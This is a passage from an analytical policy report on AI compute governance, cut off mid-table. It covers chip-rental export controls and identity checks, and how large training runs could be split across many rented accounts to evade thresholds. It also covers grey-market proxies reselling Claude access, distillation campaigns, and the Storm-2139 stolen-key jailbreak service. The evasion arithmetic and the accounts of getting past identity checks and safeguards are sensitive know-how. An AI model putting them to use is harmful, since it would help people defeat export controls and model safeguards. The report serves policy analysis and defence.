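| Jakarta | Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company | Aivres, a US server maker, sold Indosat the servers; Indosat rented them out itself | INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai | Sale and rental both apparently lawful |
| Osaka | Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company | Another company stood between Datasection and Tencent | Tencent | Rental apparently lawful |
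| Megaspeed | Megaspeed | An alleged network of related firms | Alleged customers in China | Under criminal investigation |

In Jakarta, each step was lawful on the facts reported. Aivres could sell to Indosat without a licence because Indosat was neither Chinese nor owned by a Chinese parent company, and Indonesia was not under a special restriction at the time. Indosat could rent the chips to INF Tech because BIS did not control rentals, as long as the work didn't support uses such as Chinese military intelligence. According to the Journal, Indosat had INF Tech lined up as a customer before it bought the servers. An identity check would have confirmed that INF Tech was the end user, which the parties already knew, and the deal would have gone ahead.

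In the Osaka case, an intermediary signed the contract and another company used the chips. If Datasection had checked only the intermediary, its customer record would have been accurate but would not have identified the user. The new rule's "indirect access" wording fits this case well. An operator in Datasection's or Indosat's position would now need a licence to continue such an arrangement, because thousands of Blackwell chips far exceed the threshold.

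Megaspeed is harder to judge. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company started in 2015 as 7Road International. The New York Times reported in 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so the company now needs a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says its business was lawful. The company has also said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to an AFP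 profile in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends partly on facts that a KYC check should uncover. Buying chips in Singapore and renting them to a Chinese company could have been lawful, but moving them to China without a licence would have been illegal. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the purchases would also have needed a licence, wherever the chips were kept. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider some chip exports to China case by case, but it kept a presumption of refusal for companies outside China whose headquarters or parent is Chinese.

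The chain is even harder to trace below Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal linked a Chinese national facing fraud charges in Singapore to several firms that allegedly supplied Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers, according to ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026). No court has yet tested those allegations. If they are true, finding the end user would require comparing records from several companies, some of which might have an incentive to keep poor records.

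The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly intervention can work after chips have changed hands. According to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, seventeen months before the blacklisting. Neither step could by itself switch off the chips Megaspeed already had. A cloud company that still owned those chips could have ended a customer's access the same day, which is the advantage of renting that Egan and Heim emphasise.

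Morrison Foerster warns that the lawfulness of older arrangements may not be settled. The firm describes several of the new rule's assertions about past deployments for Chinese companies as "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend deals they thought were plainly allowed.

### When the customer is an agent

Imagine a Danish start-up whose agent rents eight H100s from an American cloud company for a month. The start-up needs them only during the day, so its agent sells the night hours to other agents. The cloud company sees only one account, in the start-up's name.

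Under Egan and Heim's scheme, this rental would be far too small for the full KYC process. For a much larger rental, the cloud company would check the start-up, its directors and its owners, but not the agent, which has no passport or company registration. Egan and Heim considered AI agents as possible customers in a footnote about a model that spreads like a computer worm and acquires compute for itself. They wanted providers to make sure that anyone who gets compute is a "legitimate legal entity". That would keep out an agent with no one behind it, unless it could borrow or steal a real company's identity. The Danish start-up's agent would pass because it has a real company behind it, but the cloud company would learn nothing from the check about the agents that buy from the start-up's agent at night.

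The 2024 proposal would have gone further with this small rental, requiring the cloud company to verify the start-up as a foreign customer. If the start-up was also a foreign reseller, it would have needed its own identification programme to collect its buyers' names, addresses and payment details. An agent paying through x402 might supply only a payment address and an internet address, so the start-up's agent would have had to turn it away or ask it to prove who its principal was.

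The start-up may not have been a reseller under the proposal, which defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who had opened an account to supply computing to someone else. The start-up opened its account for its own work, and the agent began selling spare hours afterwards. A regulator could reasonably argue that the start-up became a reseller when the sales began. The start-up could reply that it hadn't opened the account for that purpose and didn't know about the sales. A rule for agents would need to depend on how the account is currently used, and would have to say whether an agent's decision to resell gives its principal a provider's duties.

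The November 2026 rule would have little effect here. Eight H100s are about 1% of its threshold, so the night-time sales alone would not trigger a licence requirement, even if every buyer worked for a Chinese company. A buyer could also rent from hundreds of such sellers and stay below the threshold at each data centre. The next section covers whether computation spread out this way would be useful for training.

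Agents could also make the checks easier. The start-up could require every buying agent to present a signed credential naming its principal, then automatically check the principal against a sanctions list before each sale. But none of the three schemes requires such a credential, and a seller that insisted on one would lose customers to sellers that didn't.

### Cost, privacy and moving abroad

Cost is the most obvious objection to checking everyone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They reply that a compute scheme would cost far less, because it would affect only a few very large customers and the well-resourced companies that serve them. That is a good answer for frontier training but not for agents. The scheme would be cheap because it leaves small buyers alone, so the cost objection would apply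 again if a regulator lowered the threshold far enough to cover an agent's purchases.

It would take less work to check principals once and let their agents reuse the result. Egan and Heim propose something similar, a tiered system with light checks for cloud customers in general and thorough ones for customers near the frontier. A light check could be enough to connect a purchase to a real person or company, but it would not establish who bought the compute next.

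Customers also worry about privacy because they put valuable code and data on rented processors. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing that code and data. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can run their scheme using information it already has, namely identity records, chip hours and the way the processors are connected. But if a reseller has to give the cloud company its customer list, the cloud company could bypass the reseller and sell to those customers directly, a problem this reply doesn't address.

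The 2024 proposal partly addressed this by having the reseller do the checking. Providers could also compare customer lists using private set intersection, which Egan and Heim mention. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the names on both lists while keeping the others secret. The names must match, so a buyer that uses a different shell company with each provider would not show up unless the providers first identified the owners correctly. In the US, competition law may also restrict what rival providers can share.

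Customers who dislike the checks can move to a provider in another country. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big AI training run, though only a minority had the right chips. They acknowledged that strict rules in one country could drive away customers who valued privacy. Heim and colleagues concluded that their scheme would work only if many countries adopted it.

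Other countries have few rules that would fit with it. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI, so a cloud company that only rents out processors has no comparable duty to identify its customers' customers. Britain regulates cloud companies mainly for the security of their own services. Singapore has published voluntary guidance on security and resilience for cloud companies, and its prosecutors have used fraud law in the chip cases. The charges they brought in February 2025 concern alleged lies to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Fraud law can punish buyers for such lies, but it doesn't require sellers to ask who the end user is.

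The November rule tries to get around this by following American chips wherever they go. A data centre can't escape it by moving from California to Malaysia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless the company has a US headquarters or parent. These controls give the US considerable influence as long as data centres want American chips. But they also give data centres with Chinese customers a reason to buy Chinese chips, and Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on cloud access would push China to concentrate on its own chips. The American rule would not cover customers who switched to those chips.

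## Can a large training run go unnoticed when it is rented in pieces?

Someone who wanted to train a powerful model unnoticed could rent a few hundred processors from each of many sellers, so that no single rental would look unusual. But the processors are only useful if they can work together, which is much harder for training than for running a finished model.

### Why the rules count arithmetic

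Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates the total number of these operations with the standard formula, which multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵.

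Lawmakers use a model's total training compute as a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how dangerous, it might be. Egan and Heim point out that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute. But a compute provider can estimate the total from its billing records alone.

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours rented and the share of top speed that training usually achieves. The result is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, since the customer may have run several small jobs or left chips idle. Power readings and counters on the chips can make the estimate more precise.

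Workload classification means working out what the operations were for. A big training run in one place uses tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, and the chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the outside. Software trained on such signals has distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, researchers mostly tested these methods on jobs they had run themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. Splitting a run also removes two of the best signs of large-scale training, because each piece uses only a few hundred chips and has to exchange data with the outside.

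### The arithmetic of a split rental

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 40% of its top speed. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems have a top speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip, so at the same 40% they would do 9 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ operations then looks like this:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 31 million |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 14,300 |
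| Chips per account, over 100 accounts | 320 | 143 |
| Operations per account | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Heim and colleagues put the number of H100s at about 60,000, which implies roughly half as much useful work per chip. The GB200 column may be optimistic too. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open model that uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run was to use 11 GB200 systems, or 792 chips, for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, barely above the H100 figure. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips.

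Each of the 100 accounts performs 1% of the threshold, whichever chip the customer uses, so no account would trigger the warnings that Egan and Heim suggest providers set at 50% and 80%. If someone added up all of the end user's accounts, the total would be 100%.

Lowering the threshold for each account to 10²⁴ would not help much. It would catch Marin, which publishes its code and training logs as it goes, but the evader could stay under it by opening 200 accounts. An account threshold would also flag a reseller that rented 32,000 chips and divided them among 100 unrelated companies, even if none of them was training anything large.

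*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this kind of splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Splitting deposits this way is a crime in the US, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day.

Heim and colleagues thought that the scale of frontier training would make structuring difficult. Each generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, an evader would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. But this assumes one account per provider. Resellers could give an evader ten accounts at each of ten providers, all in different names.

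An evader could also train in stages, moving a half-finished model from one provider to the next. Monitoring the rate of use as well as the total, as Heim and colleagues propose, is a good way to catch this. A customer who rents 32,000 chips for nine days completes only a tenth of the run but uses computation as fast as a frontier developer. However, an evader can defeat both measures by renting 320 chips in each of 100 places at once.

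### What splitting costs

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different batches of text and share their corrections to the model after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic by letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing. Sites can also compress what they send.

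Each site's copy of the model drifts from the others while the sites work alone, so averaging their corrections wastes some of the training. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one. By the same rule, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as many. To match a single-site run of 10²⁶ operations, the evader would then need about 79,000 H100s, or nearly 800 per account. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from $139 million to about $340 million. That would deter most companies, but not a government or a very rich developer with a strong reason to hide. The loss could be smaller, since Rahman reports that it shrinks as models get larger.

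Chip failures are less of a problem for a run split across separate sites, because the other sites can carry on when one fails. In a tightly connected cluster, one failure can stop the whole run. Meta had one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1. At that rate, the 32,000-chip run would have about 15 failures a day. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports Google DeepMind simulations with high failure rates, in which conventional training spent 27% of its time on useful work and a newer version of DiLoCo spent 88%.

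The burden of coordination is harder to estimate. An evader with 100 accounts must arrange and pay for 100 contracts, and many more people might notice something and report it. Software can do some of the coordination, as the runs below show.

Hundreds of very small sellers could together support a modest training run, but not one near the frontier. The Danish start-up from the last section has an agent that sells the night hours of eight H100s. If 300 such sellers each supplied twelve hours a night for 90 days, they could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. After the loss from splitting the work, that would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations on a single site.

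### What developers have actually trained this way

The largest well-documented training run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval and earn rewards through the Bittensor network. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 did overall. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and selected which ones to use. The participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results.

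Companies have also tested training across data centres. Google DeepMind trained a model across four US regions, and NVIDIA trained one of its Nemotron models at two sites 1,000 km apart.

| Run | Parameters | Separate sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | 4 regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on the same links |
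| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 2 data centres | Over 96% of single-site speed |

These efficiency figures measure speed, not how much the model learned. Covenant-72B provides encouraging evidence that a model can still learn well when its training run is split. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 is an old baseline, dating from 2023. Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on the same test, about what guessing would get.

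Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of 10²⁶. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1/1,000 as much compute as frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used for training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap will close this decade because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips.

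That forecast is less reassuring about an evader rich enough to pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and a split run would need 79,000, or about 0.5% of them. Frontier companies already train across several of their own sites, and the technical notes *multicluster training* list Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. But these companies have much faster private links than a customer renting from strangers, and nobody has shown that 100 rented sites can train a frontier model.

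A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, is much more plausible. It would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days at a single site. If it were split between ten accounts, each would need about 500 H100s, allowing for the efficiency lost by splitting the run. Covenant-72B has already involved twice as many sites.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion for an evader who buys chips, hides them in clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s, links the clusters over slow internet connections and has about two years to train. The hardware would cost $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, but the larger run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned single-site run of about 2 × 10²⁵. The estimates extrapolate to thousands of model copies from experiments with at most 16, so the figures for the largest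 runs are very uncertain.

### Running a model is easier to split

Once a model is trained, each request to it is a separate job. A hundred rented clusters can each load a copy and answer different requests without communicating, so splitting the work adds little overhead beyond managing the accounts. Training thresholds don't count the computation used to answer requests, and Egan and Heim leave it out of their scheme.

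Some training now looks like ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. A provider that rented out one of those machines would have seen it answering questions and might reasonably have concluded that no training was going on.

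### Adding up the records

To catch a training run split across providers, someone has to add up the buyer's use at all of them. Egan and Heim want providers to share the information needed to do this. They think competition law need not prevent it, since US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

If providers exchanged customer records directly, each would learn about its rivals' customers. Private set intersection could limit this to the names of customers they share, but its basic form doesn't add up the hours each customer rented. A regulator could add them up, but it would then know how much compute every AI company was renting, and foreign customers might not trust it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects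 privacy better but would miss a split run, because no single provider would have grounds for suspicion.

A narrow register held by a regulator looks like the best compromise. It would record the verified end user, chip type and hours for each rental above, say, 50 H100s. An evader could split a run into smaller rentals, but each extra site makes training less efficient. By Epoch AI's rule, an evader renting fewer than 50 H100s per account would need more than 3,000 accounts to match a single-site run of 10²⁶ operations.

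With confidential computing, the provider could still count chips and hours but couldn't check whether 100 accounts were running the same program. The register's main weakness is that it relies on the end user's name. If resellers don't have to pass on their buyers' names, or the buyers are shell companies, the 100 accounts would appear in the register as unrelated customers.

Investigators could look for connections in the network traffic instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring how much data each group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but finds that this would be difficult unless providers shared information. Covenant-72B shows another difficulty, because its participants never connected to each other directly. They uploaded their results to an ordinary Cloudflare storage service and downloaded everyone else's from there, so a provider would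 have seen a customer using cloud storage. Rahman adds that an evader can encrypt the traffic and vary its timing, and expects evaders to have the advantage.

Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and requiring owners to register any cluster with a lot of computing power or memory. *The Closing Window* (2026) also proposes a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. These measures would make it harder to hide chips, but someone who rents chips doesn't need to hide them. The chips can be in registered data centres, and the regulator can know where each one is without knowing that the same buyer is renting them all.

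## What happened when access to AI models was resold?

People already run businesses that secretly resell access to AI models. One market serves developers in China who want Anthropic's models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using such resellers to copy its models' abilities. Microsoft sued a network that sold stolen access to people who wanted images that Microsoft's safeguards should have blocked.

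### The transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China, and it has tightened this ban in stages. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the main stages. Anyone opening an account needs a foreign phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its photo-ID and selfie checks for selected users.

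Chinese developers avoid all of these checks by using a "transfer station" (中转站). This is a server outside China that receives a customer's requests, forwards them to Anthropic from accounts the operator controls, and sends back the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and never deals with Anthropic. OpenRouter is technically similar, but it has agreements with the model providers, while a transfer station hides its customers from them.

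The trade has several layers. Almost nobody runs all of them, and most participants never meet. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers sell them phone numbers and ways to pay. The transfer stations buy these accounts, spread customers' requests across them and replace the ones that Anthropic bans. Their customers include individual programmers, companies, developers who build Claude into their own products, and smaller resellers. A student in Chengdu might buy access from a shop on Taobao, a Chinese e-commerce site. The shop buys from a transfer station, which bought its accounts from a merchant.

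Much of this happens openly. Community pages on GitHub rank the prominent stations by current price and reliability. Qian relies on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, which are better evidence of how the trade works than of its size. Anthropic's usage figures give a hint of the size, since Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use is probably Chinese traffic passing through servers there, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies.

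When a request comes through a transfer station, Anthropic sees the station's internet address and an account in somebody else's name. Anthropic can still refuse any request that the station actually forwards to Claude, so Qian goes too far in concluding that American providers "do not control inference" (the running of a model) for these customers. Qian also warns that a terrorist could use the same methods to get help with a biological weapon. This warning is sound for a project split into many harmless-looking questions, but much weaker for a single, plainly dangerous request.

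### How a reseller can undercut the original seller

Transfer stations usually charge about one yuan (roughly 14 cents) for model access that would cost a dollar from Anthropic. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. This discount needs explaining, because resellers normally charge more than their suppliers.

Resellers can charge less than the API price partly because they exploit free trial credit, discounts for companies and universities, and subscriptions that cost far less than the same use would through the API. Suppose a $200 subscription allows $2,000 worth of use at API prices (the second figure is invented). A reseller with enough customers to use it all could charge 10% of the API price and break even. Some accounts cost the reseller nothing because somebody opened them with a stolen credit card, though Qian could not establish how common this is.

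Stations can also cheat their customers, for example by passing requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have since audited this practice, which a later section covers. Even an honest station can cost more than its price list suggests. Model providers charge very little for text they have recently processed for the same account, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. A station that keeps switching accounts loses this saving, so the customer repeatedly pays the full rate for the same text.

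The most troubling possible source of profit is customers' data. Every request and answer passes through the station's server, where the operator can keep a copy. If a programmer uses a coding agent, the copy may include private source code, the agent's reasoning and a record of which solutions worked, all of which are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers say cheap access merely attracts customers and the real profit comes from these logs.

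Qian calls systematic log sales unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but they could have come from people who saved their own conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* omitted this caveat and presented the resale of users' data as one way the stations keep prices low. Qian does think a discount of 90% or more requires log sales. The subscription example suggests otherwise, since a reseller could reach 90% without selling any data, and model substitution could lower costs further.

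If stations do sell logs, they undermine oversight in a way that identity checks can't fix. A laboratory could buy thousands of Claude's answers from a station without sending Anthropic a single request. Anthropic would see only requests from programmers who really did want help with their programs.

### What the identity checks changed

The transfer stations kept operating for at least the first two months after the checks of April 2026. Qian found them selling access at steep discounts in May. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found the same trade running in June. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model early that month, people in China soon posted their impressions of it on social media. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses several evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has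 worked to disrupt proxy networks.

According to Qian, suppliers responded to the new checks by forging documents, faking video, and paying people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. The evidence for these payments is weaker, because it comes from desk research and informal conversations. Something similar happened earlier with the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which gave accounts to people who had their irises scanned. Dealers in Cambodia and Kenya sold the scans for less than $30.

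A $30 identity can be cheap or expensive depending on how long the account lasts. The cost to a reseller per dollar of use is:

cost of the verified identity ÷ value of the use before Anthropic bans the account

If an account delivers $3,000 worth of answers before Anthropic bans it, a $30 identity adds one cent to the reseller's cost for each dollar of use, which the reseller would hardly notice. If Anthropic bans the account after $100 worth, the identity adds 30 cents, more than twice what a typical transfer station charges for a dollar of use. So identity checks can damage this market even if resellers can pass them, provided that Anthropic also finds resold accounts quickly, but they will do little if each account runs for months.

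The market's survival is therefore weak evidence that identity checks cannot work. Anthropic was checking only some users, and nobody has published sales figures from before and after April. Low prices in May suggest that the checks had not made accounts much scarcer, but a station could also have kept its price down by substituting cheaper models more often.

Qian blames the market largely on the restrictions themselves, much as China's internet censorship created a business in software for getting around it. WIRED's reporting partly supports this. People in China can generally use ChatGPT with a foreign phone number and software that disguises their location, whereas Anthropic bans suspected Chinese accounts more aggressively. But price is also a motive. A developer who can get Claude for 14 cents on the dollar would have a reason to use a transfer station even if Anthropic lifted its ban.

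Neither government is doing much to stop the trade. AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, so transfer stations are illegal there too, but the authorities tend to ignore small ones. Qian sees little sign that they want to cut developers off from American models. The people who sold their faces may suffer most, since criminals can reuse a face and an identity document to open fraudulent bank accounts.

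### The three laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using resold access to distill Claude, which means training weaker models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these three to distill Claude.

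| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, image understanding, and skills for agents that use tools and computers | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
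| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools | Request data, network evidence, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for almost 80%.

All the accounts together averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. Moonshot's accounts must have been much busier, because Anthropic says the company used "hundreds" of them, which works out at several thousand exchanges per account or more. Moonshot used several types of account, and Anthropic found that this variety made them harder to recognise as a single operation.

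The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resold access to it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. It is unclear how many of those accounts are among the 24,000. The services bought access both from Anthropic and through cloud platforms, so Anthropic needed information from other companies to see the whole operation.

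Anthropic nevertheless traced the traffic through the resellers to the laboratories, and in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. It noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and some of its industry partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. If Anthropic is right, resale did not make the end users anonymous. But these users sent thousands or millions of requests with a common purpose, and a buyer who sent fifty through the same service would have left far fewer clues.

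These findings come from Anthropic, which describes its evidence but does not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in them, because it competes with the three laboratories and supports export controls. In the same announcement, it argues that the laboratories' progress depended heavily on American models and that the episode strengthens the case for those controls. The counts of exchanges are probably reliable, since Anthropic has the logs. It is much less certain how much the answers improved the laboratories' models, because Anthropic cannot see how the laboratories used the answers.

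In April 2026, the White House warned of Chinese distillation campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Qian argues that both the White House and Anthropic mistook a general market for a system that a few laboratories had designed for extraction. This is a useful correction for anyone who assumes that all 20,000 accounts served a Chinese laboratory, but it is a little unfair to Anthropic, which describes the proxies as commercial services with unrelated customers. Qian's view and Anthropic's are consistent if the laboratories were large customers of a market that mostly serves programmers.

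There is also good evidence that MiniMax, at least, was not just buying ordinary users' logs. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A shift that large and fast, in requests aimed at the same few skills, looks more like a decision by one buyer than like many programmers trying a new model.

Anthropic was better at detecting the campaigns than at stopping them. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, yet the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say whether it left accounts open to watch them or couldn't close them fast enough. It does acknowledge that when it banned one proxy account, another replaced it. Since then it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts, shared technical evidence with other companies, and tightened checks on the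 education, security research and start-up programmes that resellers had exploited most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, which could limit the damage even when it fails to identify the buyer.

### Stolen access with the safeguards removed

Some resellers sell access to a model together with a way around its safeguards. People call this "jailbreak-as-a-service". A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to produce what its developer has set it to refuse. The best-documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139.

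In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. It revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. A network had collected the keys from public places online, where customers had left them exposed.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three groups: creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to others, and users made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. They also gave users detailed instructions, so users didn't need their own stolen key or much technical skill.

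Someone who uses a stolen key is treated as the customer it was stolen from. Microsoft requires Azure customers to give accurate names and contact details, and accepts only eligible customers for the service that provides OpenAI's models. The companies whose keys were stolen had met these conditions. Microsoft's systems check requests for abuse and keep them for up to 30 days. When they confirm a problem, Microsoft normally emails the customer to ask for an explanation. Here the email would go to the company whose key was stolen. It could alert the company to replace the key, but it could not warn or deter the person making the images.

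Microsoft sued in December 2024. A federal judge in Virginia authorised the company to seize a website the network depended on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada expected the site to yield evidence about the people behind the network and how they made money. Most of the suspects lived abroad, but Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction, partly because the network used a ".net" address and a company in Virginia manages those addresses.

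The seizure also set members against each other. Some speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and others wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame their associates. One anonymous emailer alleged that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft had filed its case against ten unidentified people. By February 2025 it could name four, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

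Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes seven of the network's users. Four allegedly made harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three allegedly had unlawful access but did not appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules. Seven people are too few to estimate how common each group was among all users, but even a service built for abuse seems to have attracted some people who just wanted free or cheap access.

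The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, interim orders that don't decide whether the allegations are true. In March 2025, Microsoft sent criminal referrals to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol (Microsoft, 2025). For this case, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions that runs to June 2026, mentions only the seizure. For two other criminal services, it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt.

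Seizing the site disrupted the network, but Microsoft could do little about access to its competitors' models. Microsoft alleges that two of the defendants ran proxies that also worked with several other companies' AI services, and that a third had one designed for Google's cloud. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that in June 2026, at Google's request, a New York judge barred another group, an alleged Chinese cybercrime operation, from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. Such an order is hard to enforce if the group's members can buy access to Gemini from a reseller, because Google would first have to recognise them.

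Criminals who depend on commercial models take a risk, because the provider can read their requests, revoke their access and improve its safeguards against the methods it sees, as Microsoft did. Microsoft also attaches a record of origin to the images its AI services produce, which helped investigators trace many of the pictures. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own processors would avoid these risks. Storm-2139 stole keys instead, which suggests that commercial models were better or easier to use in 2024.

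### How quickly sellers recover

Qian reports that the supply chain can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban. This is possible because the roles are separate. When Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the merchants still have more accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude.

Disrupting the suppliers might therefore achieve more than banning accounts one at a time, and Microsoft has some evidence of this from outside AI. A group called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. The group persisted, though, and in July 2024 Microsoft obtained a second injunction against three defendants in Vietnam, who had violated the first, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

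Criminals have also rented computing power. RedVDS supplied them with cheap, disposable virtual computers, which they used for fraud, sometimes with the help of AI tools. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported losses in the United States from March 2025 until January 2026, when Microsoft and several police forces took it down. Because many separate frauds used RedVDS, closing it affected all of them at once.

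### What might carry over to agents

People ran all of these markets, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. Some of that work would be much easier to automate than the rest.

| Job | Who did it | Could an agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
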